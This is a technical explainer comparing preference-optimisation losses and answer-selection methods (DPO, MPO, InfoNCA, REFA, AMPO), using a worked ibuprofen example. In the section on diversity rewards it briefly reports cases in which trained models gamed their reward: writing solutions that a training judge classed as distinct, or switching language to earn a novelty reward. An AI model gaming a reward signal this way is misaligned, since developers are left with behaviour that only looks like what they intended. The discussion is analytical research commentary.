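The gradient for a rejected answer is $u_i/(A+B)$, which is always positive. Gupta and colleagues prove that the loss reaches its minimum only as the probabilities of all the rejected answers approach zero. They regard this as an advantage, since a developer presumably wants the model to stop giving bad answers. But lowering the probability of an already improbable answer has side effects, and MPO uses more rejected answers than DPO does.

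The side effects come from the way a model computes probabilities. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by their total. For example, three possible tokens might have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. If training lowers the third, one gradient step of size 1 on its log-probability changes the scores by +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95, and the probabilities become 81%, 18% and 1%.

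The second token has lost more than a quarter of its probability, although nobody rejected it, and the most likely token has gained what it lost. A minority mode can shrink this way even when it never appears in the training data. Real models share parameters across millions of contexts, so the effect won't be as neat, but it is a reason to be careful about adding rejected answers that the model would seldom have given anyway.

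### All pairs, full rankings and target shares

The simplest way to use more answers is to keep the DPO loss and apply it to all 36 pairs. This requires knowing which of any two answers is better, which reward scores or a ranking can provide. At the start of training, each pair pushes its winner up and its loser down by the same amount, so the total push on an answer depends only on how many more pairs it wins than it loses. Answer y7 ranks fifth of nine, so it wins four pairs and loses four, and its pushes cancel.

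The Plackett–Luce model works on the whole ranking at once. It pictures someone choosing the best answer from the full pool, then the best of the remainder, and so on to the end, always with chances proportional to strength:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_n) = \frac{u(a_1)}{u(a_1)+u(a_2)+\dots+u(a_n)} \times \frac{u(a_2)}{u(a_2)+\dots+u(a_n)} \times \dots \times \frac{u(a_n)}{u(a_n)}$$

Here $a_1$ is the top-ranked answer and $a_n$ the lowest, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The loss requires a complete and trustworthy ranking, including the order of the four useless answers, even though that order doesn't matter.

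InfoNCA, from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, needs a numerical reward for every answer and uses its size. Its derivation is a guessing game. Someone draws one answer from the best policy (the formula that trades reward against drift) and the rest from the reference model, shuffles them, and asks which answer came from the best policy. Given the rewards, the correct probability for answer $i$ is

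$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a temperature: the lower it is, the more the highest reward dominates. Training makes each answer's share of the total strength match $p_i$, and the gradient is simply the current share minus the target. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the result is the best policy itself. With two answers and a temperature approaching zero, the target becomes 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, and the loss becomes DPO.

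These losses give the ibuprofen answers different gradients at the first update. A negative gradient means that training makes the answer more likely. The rows have different scales, so values can only be compared within a row.

| Loss | y1 (careful) | y9 (asks first) | y8 (omission) | y7 (omission) | y3 (useless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
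| DPO, average over all 36 pairs | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0 | +0.11 |
| Plackett–Luce | −0.89 | −0.62 | −0.45 | −0.25 | +1.83 |
| MPO, split at the mean | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | +0.11 |
| MPO, top two against bottom two | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| InfoNCA, $\alpha = 0.1$ | −0.51 | −0.03 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.11 |

Only InfoNCA pushes both dangerous answers down while raising y9. It can do this because it uses the gap between 0.90 and 0.50, whereas a ranking shows only that y8 comes fourth. Plackett–Luce does worst here because it raises y7 and y8 a good deal just because four useless answers rank below them.

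InfoNCA does better in this example, but not necessarily in general. At a temperature of 1 instead of 0.1, the gradients on y7 and y8 almost vanish. Gupta and colleagues object that the method depends on reward values that are hard to get right, and that its target leaves bad answers with some share. In this example, y7 and y8 together keep a target share of 1.8%, compared with 14% for y9. A model that matches such a target keeps its less common good answers, but it also keeps a small probability of giving dangerous ones.

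Like DPO, InfoNCA fixes only the relative strengths of the answers, so all of them can become less probable while the loss improves. Chen and colleagues suggest a variant called NCA to prevent this. It classifies each answer separately, as coming from either the best policy or the reference model, which gives each strength its own target value. With nine answers, this value is nine times the target share, or about 5.5 for y1, 1.2 for y9 and 0.06 for y7. A strength above 1 means that the answer is more probable than it was before training, so under NCA y9 should become slightly more probable.

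Training on more pairs doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues trained DPO on all six pairs from UltraFeedback's four answers per prompt, and it scored about the same as with one pair. On MT-Bench, which marks chat answers out of ten, it scored 7.38 with six pairs and 7.34 with one. On AlpacaEval, it scored 90.3% with six and 90.6% with one.

### Removing the reference model

All the losses so far compare the model with a frozen copy of itself, which takes up memory. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, keep the two sets of MPO and drop the copy. The strength of an answer then has to come from the model's own probability. Since that probability shrinks with every added token, REFA takes the average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens, the strength and the loss become

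$$u(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{A}{A+\gamma B}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the importance of the rejected set. The labels are the same as for MPO: a division into preferred and rejected answers, which in practice comes from reward scores.

Without the reference model, the preferred answers no longer start with equal strength. If $\beta = 2$ and the tokens of one preferred answer have a typical probability of 0.85 while those of another have 0.30, the first answer has eight times the strength of the second before training begins. The gradients of −0.40 and −0.05 then apply from the first update, favouring the answer the model is already more likely to write. This makes the concern about rare good answers more serious.

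Averaging over tokens also creates a problem that Gupta and colleagues try to correct. They observe that longer coherent answers tend to have a higher average probability per token, since each word makes the next easier to predict. A model might therefore lower the average probability of rejected answers by making them short instead of learning what is wrong with them. The argument is somewhat loose, because the rejected answers are fixed texts during training and can't get shorter. What can change is the probability of the special token that ends an answer. REFA adds a penalty on this token:

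$$\lambda \, P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)\,\max(0,\; T - |y|)$$

In Gupta and colleagues' main version, $T$ is the length of the longest answer to that prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the longest answer has 300 tokens, a 100-token answer incurs a penalty of $200\lambda$ times the probability of stopping where it does. When they increased $\lambda$, the trained model's answers got longer, and a moderate value gave the best benchmark results.

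The penalty applies to preferred answers too, which could be awkward for y9. "Which blood-pressure medicine do you take?" is a complete and useful reply, and it is much shorter than a careful explanation of drug interactions. REFA would discourage the model from stopping there. (The paper also describes penalties that reward early stopping or aim for a set length, so a developer who values short replies has other options.)

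*DGPO* (2026), a loss for mathematical reasoning, also uses groups of answers and no reference model. Its training data start with 817 problems, and a language model writes a reversed version of each. If the original gives the total and asks for the average, for example, the reversed version gives the average and asks for the total. A second model writes three solutions to each version, and a third checks them. The preferred group holds the three solutions to the original problem, and the rejected group holds the three to the reversed one. The rejected answers are therefore correct solutions to the wrong problem, and the model learns from the contrast which direction to reason in.

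*DGPO* scores each solution using its average log-probability per token and a small added network's estimate of how well the solution fits the direction of the problem, and lowers the score when that estimate is uncertain. It then combines the scores in each group by taking the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. When its temperature and scaling settings are 1, the result is the MPO formula with different strengths. The abstract reports average accuracy gains of up to 3.6%.

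*DGPO* also presents the grouping as a way to encourage diverse reasoning, but the formula doesn't support this claim. Adding exponentials inside a logarithm gives the highest-scoring solution in a group the largest push, and the paper describes the operation as a smooth way of selecting higher-scoring solutions. The experiments can't show whether the grouping encourages diversity, because they test one solution per problem.

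### Weighting by distance from the mean

MPO treats all the answers on the same side alike at the start, though some are much better or worse than others. The weighted version, W-MPO, adds a bonus to each log-strength according to how far the answer's reward $S(y)$ lies from the prompt's mean $\bar S$. In the main text of the MPO paper, the bonus uses the absolute distance:

$$\log u'(y) = \beta \log m_\theta(x,y) + \alpha_w \,|S(y) - \bar S|$$

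An appendix that sets out the method in more detail uses the signed difference $S(y) - \bar S$ instead, which is negative for answers below the mean. REFA's weighted form is signed too, as is AMPO's. The choice has no effect on the sign of the bonus for preferred answers, but it reverses the treatment of rejected ones. The table gives the gradients for the nine ibuprofen answers at the first update, with $\alpha_w = 5$ and a split at the mean:

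| Answer | Distance from mean | No weighting | Absolute | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | +0.46 | −0.089 | −0.190 | −0.016 |
| y9 | +0.31 | −0.089 | −0.090 | −0.008 |
| y8 | +0.06 | −0.089 | −0.026 | −0.002 |
| y7 | +0.01 | −0.089 | −0.020 | −0.002 |
| y6 | −0.26 | +0.111 | +0.088 | +0.011 |
| y3 | −0.34 | +0.111 | +0.131 | +0.008 |

Absolute weighting pushes the worst answer down hardest, whereas signed weighting pushes it down less than any other rejected answer and gives the whole prompt much less weight in training. The signed bonus raises the scores of good answers and lowers those of bad ones, so the formula starts out as if the model had already learnt most of the difference between them. The appendix says the signed bonus strengthens the push against the worst answers, but the gradients on the rejected answers show the opposite.

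The difference is easiest to see with a single pair. The mean then lies halfway between the two rewards, both absolute distances are equal, and the bonuses cancel to leave plain DPO. The signed version becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta \log m_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log m_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha_w\,[S(y_w) - S(y_l)]\big)$$

The size of the first gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.018 for y1 against y3, but only to 0.32 for y1 against y9, which have nearly equal rewards. Signed weighting therefore gives the largest gradients to the pairs that differ least in quality.

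Gupta and colleagues probably used the absolute form in their experiments, since it appears in the code in their paper. The code also multiplies the bonus by $\beta$, which the formula in the main text doesn't. With $\beta = 0.01$ and the setting that did best in their tests, an answer three points from the mean on UltraFeedback's ten-point scale would have its strength multiplied by only about 1.35. The weighting in the experiments may therefore have been much gentler than the formula would make it.

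Absolute weighting reduces the damage when y7 and y8 fall on the wrong side of the mean. It cuts by more than three quarters the push that makes y7 more likely. Gupta and colleagues justify it similarly, arguing that it makes training less sensitive to noise in middling scores. But if y7 had scored 0.43 and landed correctly among the rejected answers, the same weighting would have weakened the push against it. W-MPO therefore restores some of the emphasis on the best and worst answers that a loss over whole sets was supposed to reduce.

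### Does more data per prompt remove bias?

The MPO paper includes a theorem that "alignment bias" decreases at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ when training uses $n$ preferred answers per prompt. For any measurable attribute of an answer, such as its length or whether it contains a question, this bias is the difference between the attribute's average in the trained model's answers and its average across all acceptable answers.

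The proof relies on a standard fact about sampling. If developers draw $n$ acceptable answers independently and average the attribute, the sample average typically differs from the true average by at most $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the attribute's standard deviation. Going from two answers to eight halves this bound. The proof then sets the trained model's average equal to the sample average.

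The MPO loss doesn't justify that last step, because the loss depends only on the total strength of the preferred answers. Suppose a preferred set contains one answer that includes a question and one that doesn't. The loss can approach zero whether the model's answers include a question half the time, always or never. The proof doesn't use the loss or the rejected answers, so it would apply equally to any method that reproduced the sample average.

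The other difficulty is that high-scoring answers aren't an independent sample of acceptable ones. Suppose 40% of a model's answers explain the drug interaction, 40% first ask which medicine the person takes, and 20% are useless, and that explanations always score slightly higher than questions. Half of the acceptable answers are questions, but if a developer keeps the top two of five answers, questions make up only about 20% of the preferred ones. Sampling more answers per prompt makes the bias worse in this case, because questions make up almost none of the top 40% of a much larger pool.

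Even if the answers were independent, the theorem would give little reason to prefer sets over pairs. Its measure of bias averages the error over all prompts before taking its size, so errors on different prompts largely cancel. With the 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback and a single acceptable answer for each, the typical error in the overall average is already about 0.4% of a standard deviation. A larger random sample would better represent the acceptable answers to any one prompt, but the measure barely reflects that improvement.

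Wang and colleagues make a more modest claim about sample size, and it holds up better. They treat each group as a distribution and estimate the loss from $k$ random answers per group. For a version of their method that aims for a fixed gap between the two groups' averages, they give an unbiased estimate of the loss and show that its variance falls roughly as $1/k$. This result is about how accurately the loss is estimated at each training step, and it requires the answers to be drawn at random from both groups.

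## How does semantic clustering choose the answers to train on?

Losses such as MPO can compare many answers at once, but somebody still has to choose the answers. On the ibuprofen question, choosing by score either left out y7 and y8, the fluent answers that omit the drug interaction, or put them on the preferred side. AMPO also uses the position of each answer in an embedding. For every prompt, Gupta and colleagues go through five steps:

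1. They sample a pool of answers from the model (32 per prompt in their experiments).
2. They give each answer a score from a reward model and an embedding.
3. They take the highest-scored answer as the only positive.
4. They use a selector to choose $k$ negatives from the rest of the pool.
5. They update the model with a loss like REFA's, which compares the positive with the negatives.

The update uses only $k+1$ answers, however large the pool is. The paper describes repeating the steps with new answers from the updated model, but in the experiments the answers came from the starting model.

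The selector is the new part, and the paper proposes three: BottomK, Coreset and Opt-Select. In the paper's general outline, a selector can also use the probability that the model gives each answer, but none of these three uses it.

### BottomK and Coreset

BottomK picks the $k$ lowest-scored answers. If answers tie, it picks the one least similar to those already chosen. It measures this with *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. With $k=4$, it picks y3, y4, y5 and y6, which are four versions of the same vague reply.

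Coreset first groups the answers into $k$ clusters with *k-means*, a standard method. K-means places $k$ centres among the embeddings, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Coreset then takes the lowest-scored answer in each cluster as a negative.

With y1 set aside as the positive, the best grouping of the other eight answers into four clusters is {y2}, {y3, y4, y5, y6}, {y7, y8} and {y9}. The negatives are therefore y2, y3, y7 and y9. Clustering all nine answers gives the same negatives, because y2 scores lower than y1.

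K-means can settle on a worse grouping if its starting centres are badly placed. Here it might split the useless answers into two groups and put y7, y8 and y9 together. Further steps would not fix this, and the negatives would be y2, y3, y5 and y7. Gupta and colleagues suggest the usual precaution, k-means++, which tends to choose starting centres that are far apart.

### Opt-Select

Opt-Select looks for negatives that lie close to the rest of the pool, and above all to its low-scored answers. For a set $S$ of $k$ negatives, it computes

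$$\mathrm{Cost}(S) = \sum_i e^{\bar r - r_i}\, \min_{j \in S} d_{ij}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean score, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of answers $i$ and $j$. Each answer adds its distance to the nearest negative, multiplied by a weight that is larger for worse answers. The reasoning is that pushing down one answer also pushes down its neighbours, an assumption on which the paper's optimality theorem depends.

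This is a weighted form of *k-medoids* clustering, in which the centre of each cluster, the medoid, is always one of the answers. Training requires an actual text to reject, and a k-means centre is an average position where there may be no answer.

An exact solution requires integer programming, a family of methods for optimising whole-number choices, here whether to include each candidate. There are only 70 ways to choose four answers from eight candidates, but 7.9 million ways to choose eight from 31. The code in the paper's appendix uses a shortcut: it starts with a random set and repeatedly makes the single swap that lowers the cost most, until no swap lowers it further.

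The table shows this procedure on the ibuprofen answers, starting from BottomK's choice. As in the code, the sum and the mean leave out the positive answer. The table omits the code's rescaling of scores and distances, which would change the costs but not the final selection.

| Swap | Negatives | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | y3, y4, y5, y6 | 3.63 |
| y8 replaces y6 | y3, y4, y5, y8 | 1.43 |
| y9 replaces y4 | y3, y5, y8, y9 | 0.94 |
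| y2 replaces y3 | y2, y5, y8, y9 | 0.61 |
| y4 replaces y5 | y2, y4, y8, y9 | 0.60 |
| y7 replaces y8 | y2, y4, y7, y9 | 0.59 |

The final set has the lowest cost of all 70 sets. It matches Coreset's set except that it has y4 in place of y3, and y4 is nearer the middle of the useless answers.

### Why good answers become negatives

Coreset and Opt-Select both reach y7, which BottomK misses. But they also push down the good answers y2 and y9.

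Coreset takes a negative from every cluster. It uses scores to choose which answer in a cluster to reject, but not to decide whether any should be rejected, so an answer that is alone in its cluster becomes a negative however good it is. Gupta and colleagues describe the aim as penalising "a wide variety of undesired responses", but the procedure never checks that a cluster contains an undesired response.

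Opt-Select has no such rule, but its cost has much the same effect. If y9 were left out of the negatives, the nearest negative would be at least 0.9 away, and y9 alone would add 0.62 to the cost, more than the total for the chosen set. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the worst possible answer is weighted at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as heavily as the best, which is too small a difference to keep y9 from being chosen.

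If the weights were steeper, with an exponent four times as large in the formula, the lowest-cost set would instead be y3, y4, y5 and y8. All four are bad answers, and y8 has the dangerous omission. The swap search reached this set after its first step and then moved away from it.

A simpler remedy is to remove the high-scoring answers before clustering. If a developer kept only answers that score below 0.6 and asked for two clusters, Coreset would select y3 and y7 and not y2 or y9. This relies on the reward model to recognise good answers, but AMPO already relies on it similarly when it picks the lowest-scoring answer in each cluster.

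The loss may make the problem worse. AMPO's printed formula includes the signed bonus described for W-MPO, which strengthens the downward push on the better-scored negatives. If the bonus has a coefficient of 5 and the model's own probabilities give all the answers equal strength, y2 gets 50% of the total push on Coreset's four negatives, y9 gets 39%, y7 gets 9% and y3 gets less than 2%. Without the bonus, each would get 25%. The paper doesn't report the coefficient used in its experiments, so the effect there may have been much smaller.

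### How many clusters?

The number of negatives, $k$, is also the number of clusters, and it changes which answers the model learns to avoid:

| $k$ | Coreset | Opt-Select |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y3 | y5 |
| 2 | y3, y7 | y4, y8 |
| 3 | y2, y3, y7 | y2, y4, y8 |
| 4 | y2, y3, y7, y9 | y2, y4, y7, y9 |
| 5 | y2, y3, y5, y7, y9 | y2, y3, y5, y7, y9 |

With $k=1$, Coreset gives the ordinary best-versus-worst pair. The best result comes from $k=2$, even though the pool has four response modes. At $k=2$, both methods select one useless answer and one with the omission, and neither selects a good answer. This is partly luck, because Coreset leaves out y9 when the coarse grouping puts it with y7 and y8, which score lower. In another pool, the same grouping could hide a fault.

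Gupta and colleagues' analysis of Coreset assumes that the answers form exactly $k$ natural clusters of limited width. They expect answers to fall into a few groups when sampling isn't too random, but concede that the assumptions may be too strict in practice. A factual question and a request for a story, for example, probably don't produce the same number of clusters. Gupta and colleagues don't report which $k$ or which embedding model they used in their experiments, so it's hard to judge how well the clusters matched real differences between answers.

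Other methods let the number of groups vary. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) starts a group with the first ungrouped answer, adds every remaining answer whose cosine similarity to it reaches a threshold, and repeats. On the ibuprofen line, a maximum distance of 0.5 recovers all four modes. But a threshold can be as hard to choose as $k$. At a maximum distance of 1.05, the procedure gives three groups when it starts from y1 and two when it starts from y3.

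Very small clusters are a problem for any of these methods, because a lone answer may be excellent or terrible. Coreset takes one negative from each cluster, so it treats a lone answer the same as the largest cluster. *R²PO* (2026), which trains models to reason, measured the variety of answers with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and labels everything outside them as noise. HDBSCAN would almost certainly label y9 as noise. A selector that ignored noise would then avoid training the model against y9, but it would also fail to train it against a lone answer that recommended a lethal dose.

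There is little direct evidence on the best number of clusters. *GAW-PO* (2026) tests a related method, which clusters preferred answers across a whole dataset by how training on them would change the model's parameters. If a token in a rejected answer would change the parameters in a similar direction to one of these clusters, the method protects that token from having its probability lowered. Four clusters gave an average benchmark score of 47.94, compared with 47.82 for the original method, which uses a single average direction. Eight clusters also did slightly better than one, but two did worse. These differences are too small to settle the question, but protecting the good parts of a rejected answer could be useful for y2 and y9.

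### What an embedding puts together

The invented positions in the example separate the answers by the differences that matter to the person asking, but real embeddings often capture a text's topic better than what it claims about that topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) illustrates this with "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share a topic but have opposite meanings.

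In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants differ only by the words "very well" and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. One sentence pair is weak evidence, but *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found a similar problem when comparing biomedical sentences with versions containing a negation or an antonym. In every model tested, these pairs had a higher average similarity than pairs that experts had rated as nearly the same in meaning, though the set was too small for a significance test.

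Embedding models can also miss differences between numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 of them could pick out a text with the right numerical details. Their average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. They did best on decimals such as 0.5, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers. An embedding model might therefore place an answer that recommends 4,000 mg of ibuprofen very close to one that recommends 400 mg.

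Embeddings also capture differences in method poorly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems and had people judge whether each pair used the same approach. Embedding distance often didn't match these judgements, for two reasons. Solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the restated question and the setup, which hides differences in approach. Small changes in wording or notation, such as writing $y=mx+b$ as $mx-y+b=0$, were also enough to put solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different ones.

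Lee and colleagues then tested several measures of variety on sets of four solutions. The measures usually distinguished sets with one approach from sets with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. Choosing a negative from every mode requires these finer distinctions.

The effect of a clustering error depends on which answers are grouped together. If y7 and y8 shared a cluster with y2, Coreset would still reject y7, because it has the lowest score of the three, but it would not reject y2. If they shared a cluster with the useless answers, Coreset would reject y3, and the omission would not appear among the negatives. Splitting a group can also do harm, because two clusters of careful answers that differ only in style would supply two good answers as negatives.

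A negation that the embedding doesn't capture is most dangerous when the reward score doesn't reflect it either. If an answer that wrongly calls the combination safe has the same embedding and score as a correct one, a selector that uses only embeddings and scores cannot distinguish them.

### Grouping by mutual entailment

The main alternative is Kuhn and colleagues' test of whether two answers imply each other. It is the basis of *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues developed the measure further in 2024 to detect made-up answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes the grouping as a greedy procedure. In the version that *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) gives as pseudocode, the first answer starts a group. Each later answer joins a group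 if it and that group's first member imply each other, and otherwise starts a new one, so nobody has to choose $k$.

In principle, this suits the ibuprofen question well. Suppose y7 is y1 without the sentence about the interaction. Then y1 implies y7 but y7 doesn't imply y1, so the test separates them, whereas an embedding would probably place them close together. A negation or a wrong dose also breaks the implication.

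The same strictness becomes a drawback with long answers. Most pairs of 200-word answers differ in some detail, such as a remark about taking the tablets with food, so nearly every answer could end up in its own group. A rule that takes a negative from each group would then use almost the whole pool as negatives.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* compares groupings with those of human annotators. Its figures for agreement on whether two answers belong together, in two test conditions, are:

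| Method | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by a large language model | 84% | 80% |
| Entailment, judged by a smaller specialised model | 85% | 89% |
| Distance between embeddings | 82% | 79% |

Entailment's advantage here is clear only for the smaller model in the second condition. On another measure of agreement, embeddings did best in the first condition. *Anchor and Check* (2026) found that 8% of 200 pairs of short answers grouped by a small entailment model clearly didn't belong together. Larger models may do better. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which a language model grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, and most of its errors came from splitting up long-winded refusals. None of these results covers long advice, where accurate groups would matter most for AMPO.

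Embeddings also require less computation. *HEDGE* (2025) points out that the number of entailment checks grows with the square of the number of answers, while an encoder processes each answer only once. For a pool of 32, checking every pair in both directions takes 992 model calls, against 32 for embeddings. The greedy procedure needs fewer entailment checks when there are few groups. To reduce computation, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) returns to embeddings for short answers, and encodes each answer with its question so that a bare "yes" keeps its context.

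### Training methods that reward distinct answers

Several newer methods group answers by meaning or strategy but use the groups to promote good answers instead of choosing negatives. One is DARLING, from Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). It adapts the *NoveltyBench* classifier to longer texts and uses it to decide which answers are equivalent. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. DARLING uses these rewards in a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

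In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a larger language model to group solutions by overall strategy. They divide each solution's GRPO advantage by $f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the number of solutions in its strategy group and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. A correct solution with a rare strategy is therefore reinforced more than one of many similar correct solutions.

The table below shows how each method would treat the ibuprofen answers if the four response modes were the groups. A positive number means that training would make the answer more likely. Numbers can be compared only within a row.

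| Method | y1 | y2 | y9 | y8 | y7 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.54 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.13 |
| DARLING | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.32 |
| *Rewarding the Rare*, $\alpha=1$ | 0.77 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.28 |

Both new methods move y9 ahead of y2, and Hu and colleagues' gives it the largest push of all. AMPO would push y9 down if given the same groups. Neither new method deals with y7 and y8, which still become slightly more likely. Hu and colleagues' formula also softens the penalty for common faults. Each of the four useless answers gets a quarter of its usual push down, while an answer whose fault appears only once gets the full push.

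How a method measures the difference between answers affects what the model learns. Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On AlpacaEval 2, the two versions had similar length-controlled win rates of 53.8% and 55.2%. But on NoveltyBench, the model trained with the sequence count gave 3.59 distinct answers, against 5.49 with the classifier. In mathematics, the sequence-count version was often rewarded for switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

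*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) uses embeddings as the reward signal. Its method, DQO, arranges the dot products of the answers' embeddings in a table and takes its determinant, which is zero if any two embeddings are identical. Average distance can miss such duplicates, because a set made up of two pairs of identical answers can still have a high average. The determinant still depends on the embeddings capturing the right differences.

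Lee and colleagues tested whether DQO, which rewards distance between embeddings, preserves different approaches to mathematics problems. They used a language model as the judge, after checking that it agreed with their human labels on 85% of pairs. DQO did slightly better than ordinary GRPO in a 3-billion-parameter model, where the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 before training to 1.85 with DQO and 1.79 with GRPO. It did worse in a 7-billion-parameter model, where the average fell from 1.96 to 1.51 with DQO and 1.76 with GRPO.

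Basing rewards on a judge's groups didn't work either. Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model with a second language model as judge, using three reward formulas that favoured small groups. The average number of approaches, as measured by the original judge, which took no part in training, fell to between 1.43 and 1.50, lower than with ordinary GRPO. The decline was much smaller when measured by the judge used in training, apparently because the model had learnt to write solutions which that judge classed as different.

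This is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' report that their method increased the number of human-identified strategies. The two teams used different models and put the judge's groups into the reward in different ways, and Lee and colleagues tried judge rewards on only one small model. AMPO may be less prone to this problem because it uses clusters only to choose training answers and never rewards the model for appearing varied.

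Grouping answers by strategy, even perfectly, can fail to separate faulty answers from correct ones. *Poly-EPO* (2026), a method for training models to explore different lines of reasoning, instructs its judge to ignore the final answer. The judge puts a correct solution and one with an arithmetic slip in the same group if their reasoning is otherwise identical, and puts degenerate answers in a separate group. This suits counting strategies, but a developer who wants to suppress the slip needs either groups that separate the two solutions or a score that distinguishes them within a group.

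## Does the mathematics show that covering every cluster is best?

Gupta and colleagues support AMPO with a theorem that the negatives with the lowest coverage cost also maximise the model's expected reward. But under the paper's assumptions, every choice of negatives reaches the same maximum, so the theorem doesn't justify Opt-Select's odd choices, such as rejecting the good answers y2 and y9 in the ibuprofen example. A different argument does give a reason to spread the negatives out, though not to put one in every cluster.

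### What the theorem assumes

The theory treats the sampled pool as everything the model could write. Answer $i$ has probability $p_i$, the probabilities add up to 1, and the expected reward is $\sum_i r_i p_i$. Training drives the probability of each chosen negative to zero. Two more assumptions cover the other answers:

- An answer at distance $d$ from a negative can have a probability of at most $L \times d$, where $L$ is a constant. Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Lipschitz constraint.
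- The highest-scored answer is exempt and can have any probability, however close it is to a negative.

If $L = 1$, for example, rejecting y7 limits y8 to 10%, because the two are 0.1 apart. A larger $L$ loosens the limit. Gupta and colleagues concede that a developer will rarely know $L$ exactly.

With four negatives, Opt-Select rejects y2, which is only 0.1 from y1. Without the exemption and with $L = 1$, y1 could have a probability of at most 10%, and the limits on all five remaining answers would add up to only 60%, so no policy could satisfy them. Gupta and colleagues defend the exemption on the grounds that AMPO's loss explicitly promotes the top answer.

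According to Theorem 6.1, under these assumptions, the set $S$ of $k$ negatives with the lowest coverage cost maximises the expected reward a policy can reach within the limits. The coverage cost is the weighted sum of distances that Opt-Select tries to minimise.

### Every choice reaches the same maximum

A policy that always gives y1 has an expected reward of 0.90, and no policy can do better, because 0.90 is the highest reward in the pool. This policy gives every other answer a probability of zero, so it satisfies the limits for all 70 possible sets of four negatives, and the maximum is 0.90 for every set.

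The theorem is true as stated, since the lowest-cost set is among those that reach the maximum. But BottomK's set of four useless answers also reaches it, at six times the cost, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one set to the other.

Gupta and colleagues don't raise this objection, although their proof contains the fact behind it, that the policy can always put nearly all its probability on the top answer. They then conclude that better coverage of bad answers must allow a higher expected reward. This doesn't follow, because limits only rule policies out, which can't improve the best one. In the appendix, they also claim the converse, that any set reaching the maximum must have the lowest cost, but BottomK's set is a counterexample.

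### A guarantee for the worst case

Training doesn't search for the best policy within the limits. It ends at some policy, and a developer might reasonably ask how bad that policy could be. The answer does depend on the negatives. The following bound is not in the AMPO paper, but it needs only the paper's assumptions. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the reward that a policy loses by not always giving the top answer is

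$$r_{\mathrm{top}} - \sum_i r_i p_i = \sum_i (r_{\mathrm{top}} - r_i)\,p_i \;\le\; L \sum_i (r_{\mathrm{top}} - r_i) \min_{j \in S} d_{ij}$$

Each answer adds the amount by which it is worse than the top answer, multiplied by the largest probability it can have. For four negatives in the ibuprofen example, the bound gives:

| Negatives | Chosen by | Highest possible reward | Bound on lost reward |
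|---|---|---|---|
| y3, y4, y5, y6 | BottomK | 0.90 | 1.18 × $L$ |
| y2, y3, y7, y9 | Coreset | 0.90 | 0.48 × $L$ |
| y3, y4, y5, y8 | Lowest bound using only bad answers | 0.90 | 0.34 × $L$ |
| y2, y4, y7, y9 | Opt-Select | 0.90 | 0.34 × $L$ |
| y3, y5, y7, y9 | Lowest bound of all | 0.90 | 0.28 × $L$ |

With $L = 0.2$, any policy within the limits has an expected reward of at least 0.84 if the developer uses the last set, but it could be as low as 0.66 with BottomK's set. This is an argument against using every negative on the same fault. The argument weakens as $L$ grows, and above about 2.9 even the best set gives no guarantee, because the bound then exceeds 0.80, the most any policy could lose.

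But the argument doesn't support taking a negative from every cluster. The best set includes two useless answers and neither of the careful pair, y1 and y2. With only three negatives, the best choice would be y3, y5 and y8, all bad answers. Even with four, a developer can avoid rejecting any good answer and still get almost the same guarantee as with Opt-Select's set.

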